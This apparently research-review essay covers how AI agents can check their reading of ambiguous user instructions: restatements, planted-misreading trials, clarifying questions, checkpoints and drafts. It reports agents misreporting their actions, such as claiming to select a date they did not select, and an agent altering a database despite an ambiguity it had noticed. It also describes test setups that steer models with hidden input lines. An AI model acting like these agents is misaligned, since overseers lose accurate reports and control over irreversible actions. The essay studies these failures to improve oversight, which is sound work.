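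Fang and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous. A restatement check could help produce such a request. For example, a manager's instruction to "clean up the old customer records" is too vague to compare with a database query, but the agent could restate it as "merge duplicates among the records from before 2015, and delete nobody." Once the manager has approved that sentence, a second model could compare it with each query the agent prepares and alert the manager only when they differ.

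InferAct checks whether the agent's actions would fulfil the request. This suits shopping, because someone who asks for a bench will usually accept a grey bench with metal legs. But an agent that merges the duplicates and also deletes the inactive customers has still fulfilled a request to merge the duplicates. The second model should therefore also check whether the agent is about to do anything the manager has not agreed to.

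## Measuring how many misreadings a check catches

A company that uses a restatement check can count the corrections its users make, but not the misreadings they overlook. To measure the share of misreadings the check catches, the company has to know in advance which tasks the model has misread. The simplest way is to plant the misreadings itself.

Researchers already test people's vigilance this way. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff caught or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards, though only 55 per cent noticed a documented allergy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between about a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

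### Setting up the trial

The organisers first write down what each request is supposed to mean. For the customer records, the agent should merge the duplicates from before 2015 and delete no customers. Participants need to know this intent, but their brief shouldn't use the words of a correct restatement. If it says "merge the duplicates from before 2015", they only have to compare two phrases, which is much easier than what a manager does. The brief could instead explain that the new system rejects duplicates, that staff entered many customers twice until 2015, and that the finance team is still collecting old debts.

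Every participant then sends the agent the same ambiguous instruction. In a known share of cases, a hidden line in the model's input steers it to a wrong reading, for instance by defining "clean up" as deleting inactive customers. Participants don't know which cases these are.

Steering probably makes s look too high. A model given an explicit definition is likely to repeat it in the restatement, but a model that misreads a request without steering may never mention the word it misread. The organisers should therefore include some natural misreadings. If the unsteered model deletes customers in 60 runs out of 100, a brief in which the manager wants a merge will produce plenty of these misreadings.

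How well people spot planted errors depends partly on how common the errors are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of those images. As the proportion of cancerous images rose, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. A trial in which half the restatements are wrong would therefore overstate the share of misreadings that users catch at work. Making one in ten wrong is more realistic, though still high for a good model, and a trial with 100 planted misreadings would then need 1,000 requests.

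Participants also shouldn't learn during the trial which misreadings they missed. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people missed fewer cancerous cells when such cells were more common in the images they got feedback on, even though the share in the other images stayed at 20 per cent.

### Separating the effects

The organisers randomly assign participants to three groups:

- The agent acts at once, without a restatement.
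- The agent writes a restatement that the user never sees, and then acts.
- The agent shows the restatement and waits until the user approves or corrects it.

On the unsteered requests, if the model does better with a hidden restatement than with none, the improvement comes from the model rephrasing the request. Any further improvement in the third group comes from the user. The group without a restatement also shows whether the steering worked, because a planted misreading counts only if the model would have acted on it.

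In the third group, the organisers score each link separately. To measure s, people who know the intent but haven't seen the user's reply decide whether the restatement reveals the misreading. A language model may be a poor substitute for them when the error is an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that none of five kinds of remedy made AI judges useful for detecting omissions in clinical notes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer found were all omissions.

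A reply counts towards n only if it objects to the planted misreading. If a manager answers "finish by Wednesday instead", the reply doesn't count because it corrects something else. Some people may notice an error and let it pass. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of them deliberately wrong, and often seemed to recognise a bad rating without changing their own. The organisers of a trial can ask participants at the end of the session whether they let any errors pass, when the question can no longer alert them. The study's experts detected 29 per cent of the smallest planted errors and 55 per cent of the largest, so a trial should include misreadings of different sizes.

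For f, the organisers compare the resulting database with the written intent. The final result can't replace the other two measurements. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users, describes conversations that ended in the right result even though the simulated user took a shortcut that broke the task's rules.

### An invented example

In an invented example, 50 people in the third group handle 20 requests each, and the organisers plant 100 misreadings among the 1,000 requests. The restatements reveal 70 of them, users notice and correct 45 of those, and the agent acts correctly on 36 of the corrections. The catch rate, s × n × f, is 36 per cent.

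| Link | Count | Estimate | 95% interval | Catch rate if this link were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading shows in the restatement (s) | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 | 51% |
| User notices it (n) | 45 of 70 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.74 | 56% |
| Correction reaches the action (f) | 36 of 45 | 0.80 | 0.66–0.89 | 45% |

Getting users to notice every misreading the restatement shows would help more than getting the restatement to show every misreading, even though more are missed at the first link (30) than at the second (25). If users noticed all 70 visible misreadings, the agent would put 56 of them right at its current rate. If the restatement showed all 100, users would notice about 64, and the agent would put 51 right. The figure of 51 may be too optimistic, because misreadings that are hard to show, such as unstated limits, may also be hard to notice. Perfecting the link with the lowest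 probability always raises the product most, but a small improvement to f could be worth making first if it takes little effort, such as adding a reminder to the agent's instructions.

These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 100 cases. The 95 per cent interval for the catch rate is 27 to 46 per cent (by Wilson's method, which is standard for proportions). The intervals for s and n overlap too much to show which is lower. With 400 planted misreadings and the same catch rate, the interval would be 31 to 41 per cent.

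These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If the 100 misreadings come from ten requests, each shown to ten people, one unusually obvious request affects ten results. With a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same request, the trial provides only as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53, independent cases, and the interval widens to between 24 and 50 per cent. For the same number of cases, testing many different requests therefore gives a more precise estimate than repeating a few.

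#### Counting false alarms

A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a user who rejected every restatement would catch every misreading visible in one. Litvak reports that the best AI reviewer found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it's unclear how many sound passages the reviewer also criticised.

In the invented trial, 900 restatements are correct. Suppose users object to 45 of them, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and nine of these objections lead the model to do a correctly understood task wrongly. The check has then prevented 36 wrong actions and caused nine. The organisers should also record how long people spend reading correct restatements.

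Whether the check prevents more wrong actions than it causes depends on how often the model misreads requests in normal use. If it misreads only 20 in 1,000, then at the same rates the check would prevent about seven wrong actions and cause about ten. The rates would probably change too, as they did for the students looking at blood cells.

### How existing benchmarks measure intent

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced IN3, an early benchmark that tests whether models ask about missing details. GPT-4 generated more than 1,300 tasks, such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city". People then used GPT-4's suggestions to mark which tasks were vague, what was missing and how much it mattered. The city is essential for the yoga task, while the meaning of "best" is less important.

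Undergraduate-level participants discussed 108 test tasks with four models. GPT-4 asked for 75 per cent of the most important missing details, and Mistral-Interact, a small model that the researchers trained for the purpose, asked for 72 per cent. Mistral-Interact was the best at judging whether a task was vague and was correct 85 per cent of the time. But 95 of the 108 tasks were vague, so a model that called every task vague would have scored 88 per cent.

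Each model ended by summarising what the user wanted, which is close to a restatement. GPT-4's summaries included everything users had told it, and Mistral-Interact's included 96 per cent. Additions don't lower these scores, and in a preliminary test on ten tasks, GPT-4 and two other models all sometimes added details the user never gave. Qian and colleagues also gave an agent ten vague tasks with and without the clarified summary. Users judged 22 per cent of its subtasks unnecessary without the summary and 2 per cent with it. The benchmark did not measure whether users would notice and correct a wrong summary.

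Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, came closer to a trial with planted misreadings, but planted the faults in the instructions instead of in the model's reading. They started with 350 tasks that at least two of three reference models could solve. Language models then rewrote the instructions to obscure the goal, add a false assumption, remove or alter a detail, or make the wording ambiguous. Seven agents tried both the original tasks and the faulty versions. They tried the faulty versions once without asking questions and once with a simulated user who could answer them.

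On database and operating system tasks, the faults reduced success by 41 to 50 per cent on average, depending on the type of fault. In one case, an agent that could not ask questions was instructed to fill in a "sensible" value where rows were "adequately related". The agent, DeepSeek-V3, noted that the instruction was ambiguous but changed the database anyway, matching rows because they listed the same number of games.

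When agents could ask questions, their success on these tasks rose by nearly 20 percentage points if details were missing or wrong, but by only about 9 points if the goal was obscure or an assumption was false. An agent can more easily notice that a date is missing than that it has the wrong goal.

On tasks that used online services, asking made results worse. With ambiguous wording, average success fell from 64 to 39 per cent. Three of the seven agents account for over nine-tenths of that fall. Bao and colleagues found that agents often broke the required format for commands or gave up after switching to conversation. The result is better evidence of how those agents handle tools than of whether asking is useful. It is still a reason to include the group without a restatement in a trial, because an extra step can damage work that would otherwise have gone well.

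The agents could also ask for a yes-or-no confirmation before a risky action, but the main results combine this with four other ways of asking. The simulated user always knew the original intent. Two people checked whether its replies matched its assigned personalities, such as "rational" or "avoidant", but that check doesn't show whether it would notice a misreading as often as a person would.

### Whether simulated users notice errors as people do

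Simulated users are cheap enough to run on thousands of requests, and they can also answer direct questions accurately. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) manually reviewed 312 simulated replies and found only four errors. But answering a question is easier than noticing a mistake that nobody has pointed out.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, which gave more information at the start and complained less. When GPT-4o played the user, 19.1 per cent of its messages contained phrases that signalled a change of approach, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. These figures cover all messages, not only those that followed an error by the agent.

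The choice of user simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on corrections. It takes real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compares the users' next messages with those written by simulators. After a challenge, 21.2 per cent of the main simulator's replies said that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7 per cent of real replies. In a trial of restatements, a simulator with this tendency could inflate both the number of misreadings caught and the number of false alarms.

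That simulator also reacted strongly to whether the assistant was factually right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21 per cent of the time when a language model judged the assistant correct and 49 per cent when it judged the assistant incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19 and 24 per cent. The simulator sometimes corrected the opinion of the user it was playing. A manager's intent is not a fact that a simulator can look up, so these results may not carry over directly. Two Claude simulators responded to being challenged more like people did, although they pushed back much more often overall.

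Simulators can come closer to people in how often they correct an assistant. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), corrections made up 17.1 per cent of simulated users' remarks and 21.4 per cent of people's, but the human sample contained only 154 remarks. Even if the overall rates are similar, people and simulators may correct different errors.

A restatement can also help a simulated user for reasons unrelated to misreadings. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated user completed 62.8 per cent of workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8 per cent when the assistant repeated what it had just tried. The repetition reminded the simulated user which options it had already used. Researchers who ran a trial with this simulated user could see better results and wrongly conclude that the restatements had exposed more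 misreadings.

For now, a trial needs people to measure n, but the organisers can limit how much of the participants' time it takes. They can measure s first, without participants, by having someone score the restatements. They can then show participants the restatements that reveal a misreading, mixed with enough correct ones to keep errors rare. To measure f more precisely, the organisers can give each participant's written correction to the agent many times and count how often it does the right thing.

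## When to ask for a restatement, and when to do something else

A user spends time reading a restatement on every task, but the check helps only on tasks that the model has misread. It pays if

m × c × L > r + a

Here m is the chance of a misreading, c is the catch rate, and L is the extra time it takes to fix a misreading after the work instead of before it. The time the user spends reading the restatement is r, and the average time lost to false alarms per task is a.

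### Three worked cases

Suppose an agent misreads 8 per cent of a manager's requests, the check catches 36 per cent of them, as in the invented trial, and late repair takes 40 minutes. The check then saves an average of 0.08 × 0.36 × 40 = 1.15 minutes per task, while reading the restatement takes half a minute.

False alarms use up more than half of the difference. In the invented trial, users objected to 5 per cent of correct restatements, and a fifth of those objections led the agent to do the wrong thing. False alarms would therefore spoil 0.92 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.9 per cent of tasks. At 40 minutes each, the spoiled tasks would add 0.37 minutes per task overall and cut the net saving to about 17 seconds. If the agent misread fewer than about 6 per cent of requests, the check would take more time than it saved.

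The rule also leaves out waiting time. If the manager sends the request and goes into a meeting, the agent may sit idle for an hour before the manager spends 30 seconds reading the restatement.

Suppose the agent is about to delete records permanently, and rebuilding them would take 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. The check saves 0.08 × 0.36 × 6,000 = 173 minutes per task, so the reading time hardly matters. False alarms still matter, because they would add 55 minutes per task if they led to wrong deletions at the same rate as before. The agent can reduce that risk by restating the task again after every correction, so the manager has a chance to notice a mistaken correction.

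Even with the check, repairing the misreadings it misses would take an average of 0.08 × 0.64 × 6,000 = 307 minutes per task. A backup that cut the repair time to 40 minutes would save 0.08 × 5,960 = 477 minutes, far more than the restatement does. The agent should therefore make the backup first, after which the restatement again saves only about a minute.

For a list that the agent can sort again in two minutes, the check saves an average of 0.08 × 0.36 × 2 = 0.06 minutes, or less than four seconds, while reading the restatement takes 30 seconds. The check would take more time than it saved even if the agent misread half of all such requests.

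### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone systems faced the same choice in the 1990s, when speech recognition was poor. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) quotes a call to a Dutch train timetable service from someone who wanted to travel to Reuver. The system asked, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" This is implicit confirmation, which states the system's understanding while moving on to the next question. Later it asked, "So you want to travel from Eindhoven to Zutphen today at 20.00?" This is explicit confirmation, because the question only checks what the system has understood.

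Implicit confirmation saves a turn when the system is right, but when it is wrong, the caller has to reject an assumption built into the question and may also have to answer the question. Krahmer and colleagues analysed 443 replies from calls by 20 people. When the system had understood correctly, people used an average of 1.7 words to answer explicit confirmations and 3.2 to answer implicit ones. When it had made a mistake, they used 3.4 words for explicit confirmations and 7.1 for implicit ones. Even when an explicit confirmation was wrong, people replied with "no" or an equivalent word only 57 per cent of the time.

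Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* reports a 1993 comparison of two versions of an Italian timetable service. One asked callers to confirm each detail with a yes or no, while the other relied more on implicit confirmation. Twenty members of the public and 15 staff of the research centre tried both. The last column of the table shows the average length of a call divided by the success rate. This assumes that callers who failed would ring again with the same chance of success.

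| Callers | Confirmation | Successful calls | Average call | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Explicit | 77.6% | 5 min 15 s | 6 min 46 s |
| Public | More implicit | 51.0% | 3 min 20 s | 6 min 32 s |
| Staff | Explicit | 96.6% | 5 min 9 s | 5 min 20 s |
| Staff | More implicit | 83.3% | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 35 s |

For the public, explicit confirmation raised the success rate by more than 26 percentage points, and the time per success was about the same. For the staff, whom the system understood better, it raised the success rate by only 13 points and increased the time per success considerably. The break-even rule predicts this pattern, because a check that takes the same time is worth less when there are fewer misunderstandings to catch. However, these results may not be due to confirmation alone, because the explicit version also answered questions about train services,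 which made calls longer, and could ask callers to spell a name.

Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when something goes wrong. An agent could likewise state its interpretation of the instruction and carry on ("I'm taking 'old' to mean before 2015 and merging the duplicates now"). If the manager has to correct it, the agent could wait for approval on later tasks.

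An agent that states its reading of an instruction and carries on without waiting gives the manager less protection than the telephone callers had. The timetable service waited for an answer to its next question, so callers had a chance to object, but the agent may finish before the manager looks at the screen. Stating a reading without waiting therefore suits work that the agent can undo. It takes almost no extra effort, and if the result is wrong, the manager can see why from the stated reading.

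### Clarifying questions

When the agent knows that a point is unclear, asking about it usually takes less time than a full restatement. The manager can answer "Delete or merge?" in a few seconds. But the agent can only ask about ambiguities it has noticed.

*ClarEval* (2026) tests coding agents on ambiguous instructions and describes three ways they fail to clarify them. An agent may silently choose the most likely meaning, such as by taking "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. It may ask something too vague to help, such as "Can you provide more details?" Or it may invent a condition ("I will assume the data is sorted") and carry on. Stating that assumption would be useful in a restatement if the agent waited for a reply.

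In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how much the request leaves open before it takes an action, and it must ask for clarification if the score reaches a set threshold. A score of 0 means only one solution is correct, and 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. Under the break-even rule, the threshold should probably be lower when a mistake would be more serious.

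The weakness is that the model rating the request may itself have missed the ambiguity. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let coding agents decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. The paper's method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. With four agents, including one built on GPT-5.5, it balanced missed and needless questions better than the methods it was compared with.

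Agents can also combine the two approaches by offering an interpretation for the user to confirm. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests this in software projects. The agent puts questions or proposed interpretations to a simulated client, who has the full requirements and confirms or corrects them. The agent then builds the software without further help. *SWE-Clar* scores the agent's knowledge of the requirements separately from whether the software works, which distinguishes an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but wrote faulty code.

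### How long an answer stays useful

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. Each task lacked one piece of information, which the agent received after 10 to 90 per cent of the expected number of actions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks are short, at 6 to 20 actions, and the software tasks are repairs to real programs.

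| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tool tasks) | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Data source (tool tasks) | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal (software) | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Data source (software) | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Rule or limit (software) | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

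On the tool tasks, learning the goal at the start helped nearly as much as having full instructions, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 per cent of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their software results contradict this, because even the latest clarification improved agents' results. An agent can usually rewrite code, whereas a short tool task may leave no time to start again. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

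In a separate test on simulated office work, agents could ask a question at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 per cent of the way through. Newer models may ask earlier, but these results favour having the model restate the goal at the start, because that doesn't depend on the model noticing a problem.

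### Choices that appear only during the work

A restatement at the start can't reveal a misunderstanding about a choice the agent hasn't reached yet. During the merge, for example, the agent may find that staff once gave the same customer number to two different people. Circumstances can also change during the work, as when a shop runs out of an item on the user's list. And users sometimes learn what they want only when they see a result.

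An opening check can't catch a misreading about a choice that comes up only later in the task. Suppose 3 of the 8 misreadings in every 100 tasks are of this kind. The check can then catch only some of the other 5, so it saves 0.05 × 0.36 × 40 = 0.72 minutes per task, less than the 0.87 minutes that reading and false alarms take. If the agent can't settle such a choice by reading the records first, it has to stop when the choice comes up, or the user has to check the work along the way.

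### Checkpoints during the work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to put such checks. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and filling a shopping cart. The participants mostly checked the work only at the end, and seven of them disliked doing so.

Their behaviour followed a cycle of four steps:

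1. Confirm: the user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if something is wrong, the user goes back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported doing and what it had done. In one travel booking, the list of actions included "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. Another agent reported adding pizza ingredients that were missing from the final cart. A checkpoint should therefore show the actual state, such as the selected date or the changed records, alongside the agent's description.

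#### The expected-time formula

Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a formula for choosing checkpoints. Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(i+1 to m) + K(m) + R(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j, because any of them could contain the first mistake.

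- C(j) is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step j.
- P(i, j) is the probability that every step since i is correct.
- Q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m.
- D, K and R are the times to diagnose the mistake, correct it and redo the work.
- V is the expected remaining time from a verified step if the system chooses the best next checkpoint.

The user always has to go through the confirmation. If the work is correct, the agent continues from step j. If it isn't, the user also has to find and correct the first mistake and have the work repeated from the last correct step. For example, if two steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, both are correct with probability 0.81, the first mistake is at step 1 with probability 0.10, and it is at step 2 with probability 0.09.

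A program works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point. In the researchers' five-step example, the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. In the published schedule, a user who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the last two steps share a check. The printed formula doesn't exactly reproduce this schedule, so the example is best taken as an illustration.

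The simulations show the effect of reliability more clearly. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model's recommended schedule is to check after almost every step if each succeeds no more than 70 per cent of the time, but only once, at the end, if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

#### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. In each setting, everyone tried both a single check at the end and the checkpoints the model recommended. With the checkpoints, the average time per task fell by 13.5 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

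Checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29 per cent when the mistake came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Misreading the goal is usually an early mistake, so a restatement at the start comes when a check saves the most time.

The experiment probably overstates how much time checkpoints would save in normal use. Every paired task contained a mistake, but at the step accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have contained none, and on those tasks additional checks only take up time. Waiting for the agent also made up 78 per cent of the total time. A manager who does other work while waiting would gain less from a faster finish and would be interrupted more often.

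The formula also assumes that users recognise a wrong result whenever they check it. In the first study, participants missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether the result was wrong, as when an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The formula counts only time, so it can't be used to decide when to confirm an irreversible payment or deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require a check before such actions, however reliable the agent is.

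### Working on a draft

An agent can also work on a copy and let the user inspect this draft before changing the original. The draft can reveal misreadings, execution errors and choices that came up during the work. But the agent may finish a long job in pursuit of the wrong goal before anyone notices. A draft with thousands of merged records may also be harder to check than a sentence saying which records the agent will merge.

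Drafts become more attractive as agents get faster. In Zhou and colleagues' model, making work easier to repeat leads to fewer checkpoints, because mistakes are easier to fix. If an agent can merge the records on a copy in a minute, letting it try may be the quickest way to find out what it understood. Users can also fix a draft themselves. In two trials with invoices, participants preferred to download a nearly correct file and fix it rather than instruct the agent again.

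None of these studies compares a draft with a restatement, but software research gives some indirect support for checking the work itself. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, told coding agents to fix bugs with the smallest possible change. The instruction alone made no difference. When a model also inspected each finished fix and could send it back up to four times, the share of bugs solved in the largest test rose from 50.3 to 67.0 per cent. In a second round of scoring, the rise was 11 points instead of nearly 17. The support is indirect because the model was checking for unnecessary changes, while a user reviewing a draft would be checking for misreadings.

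### How much to say at the start

In an earlier version of their process, Prifti and colleagues had agents write a specification before changing any code. The agents fixed fewer bugs, because the specifications led to larger changes, and larger changes worked less often. The researchers mention this only in passing and give no figures. They also didn't test whether a user could catch a misreading in the specification.

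The result still suggests a risk in long restatements, because whatever the agent writes becomes part of its input. If the agent expands "merge the duplicates" into a plan that also standardises names and tidies addresses, and the manager approves it after a quick look, the agent will have more ways to damage the records.

It can help for the model to say more while it works. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested an in-car assistant with 45 people from a car company, who sat in a mock-up of a car. In one task, they asked for a route to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant stayed silent until it had finished. The other announced its planned steps and results along the way, such as having found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts. Both took the same total time.

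People rated the version with updates as faster, averaging 5.1 out of 7 compared with 3.9. They also trusted it slightly more and found it a little less demanding, mainly because they were less frustrated. One participant said the same information was harder to absorb when it came all at once. But the updates filled time that people would have spent waiting anyway, so the study doesn't show that they would welcome a restatement that delays the work. The assistant also followed a script, so the researchers couldn't test whether updates helped people catch misreadings.

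In interviews, participants wanted the assistant to ask whenever a request was ambiguous, even if they had come to trust it. Many wanted it to check before contacting someone or sending an email, but to choose a fast-food stop by itself. They were happy for it to say less as it proved reliable. That fits the break-even rule if misreadings have become rarer, but users may also relax because they haven't noticed the assistant's mistakes.

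### What products do now

Commercial agents differ widely in how much they tell users before finishing a task. Kirmayr and colleagues describe Cursor, a coding agent, as nearly silent until it finishes, with details available on request. Manus, a general-purpose agent, narrates each step. Perplexity, an AI search service, previews its steps but doesn't show intermediate results.

Zhou and colleagues tried nine agents and found that requests for confirmation were very rare. Most agents carried out the whole task without stopping. Some paused when they couldn't continue without something like a password, but not for the user to check the work so far. The researchers consulted some of these products in July 2025, so newer versions may behave differently.

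Some systems let users review a plan before work starts. Zhou and colleagues give Magentic-UI as an example. Claude Code also presents plans, but leaves many approvals of individual actions to Anthropic's automated check. This division makes sense under the break-even rule, because users can catch a misread goal with much less reading if they review one plan instead of dozens of separate requests.

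### Choosing a check

The table below applies the break-even rule and the evidence on each alternative. "Stakes" means how much harm a wrong result would do. An instruction counts as clear if the agent has found no ambiguity in it. The agent may have missed an ambiguity, so it should restate even a clear instruction before a serious, irreversible action. On a long task, the agent should also stop at checkpoints and whenever it meets an important choice that the user hasn't considered.

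| Stakes | Can the agent undo it? | Instruction | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Clear | Act, then report what it did | Sort a list by surname |
| Low | Yes | Ambiguous | State its reading in one sentence and carry on | Put a list "in order" |
| Low | No | Clear | Act if the user has allowed this kind of action, and otherwise ask for approval | Send a routine meeting reminder |
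| Low | No | Ambiguous | Ask one specific question and wait | Remind "the team" when the user belongs to two |
| High | Yes | Clear | Work on a copy and show the result before replacing the original | Merge duplicates created before 2015 |
| High | Yes | Ambiguous | Restate the task with the possible readings, wait for a choice, then work on a copy | "Clean up the old customer records", with a backup |
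| High | No | Clear | Prepare the action, describe exactly what it will do and wait for approval | Permanently delete a named table |
| High | No | Ambiguous | Make a backup if possible, ask about the ambiguity, then restate the prepared action and wait again | "Clean up the old customer records", with no backup |
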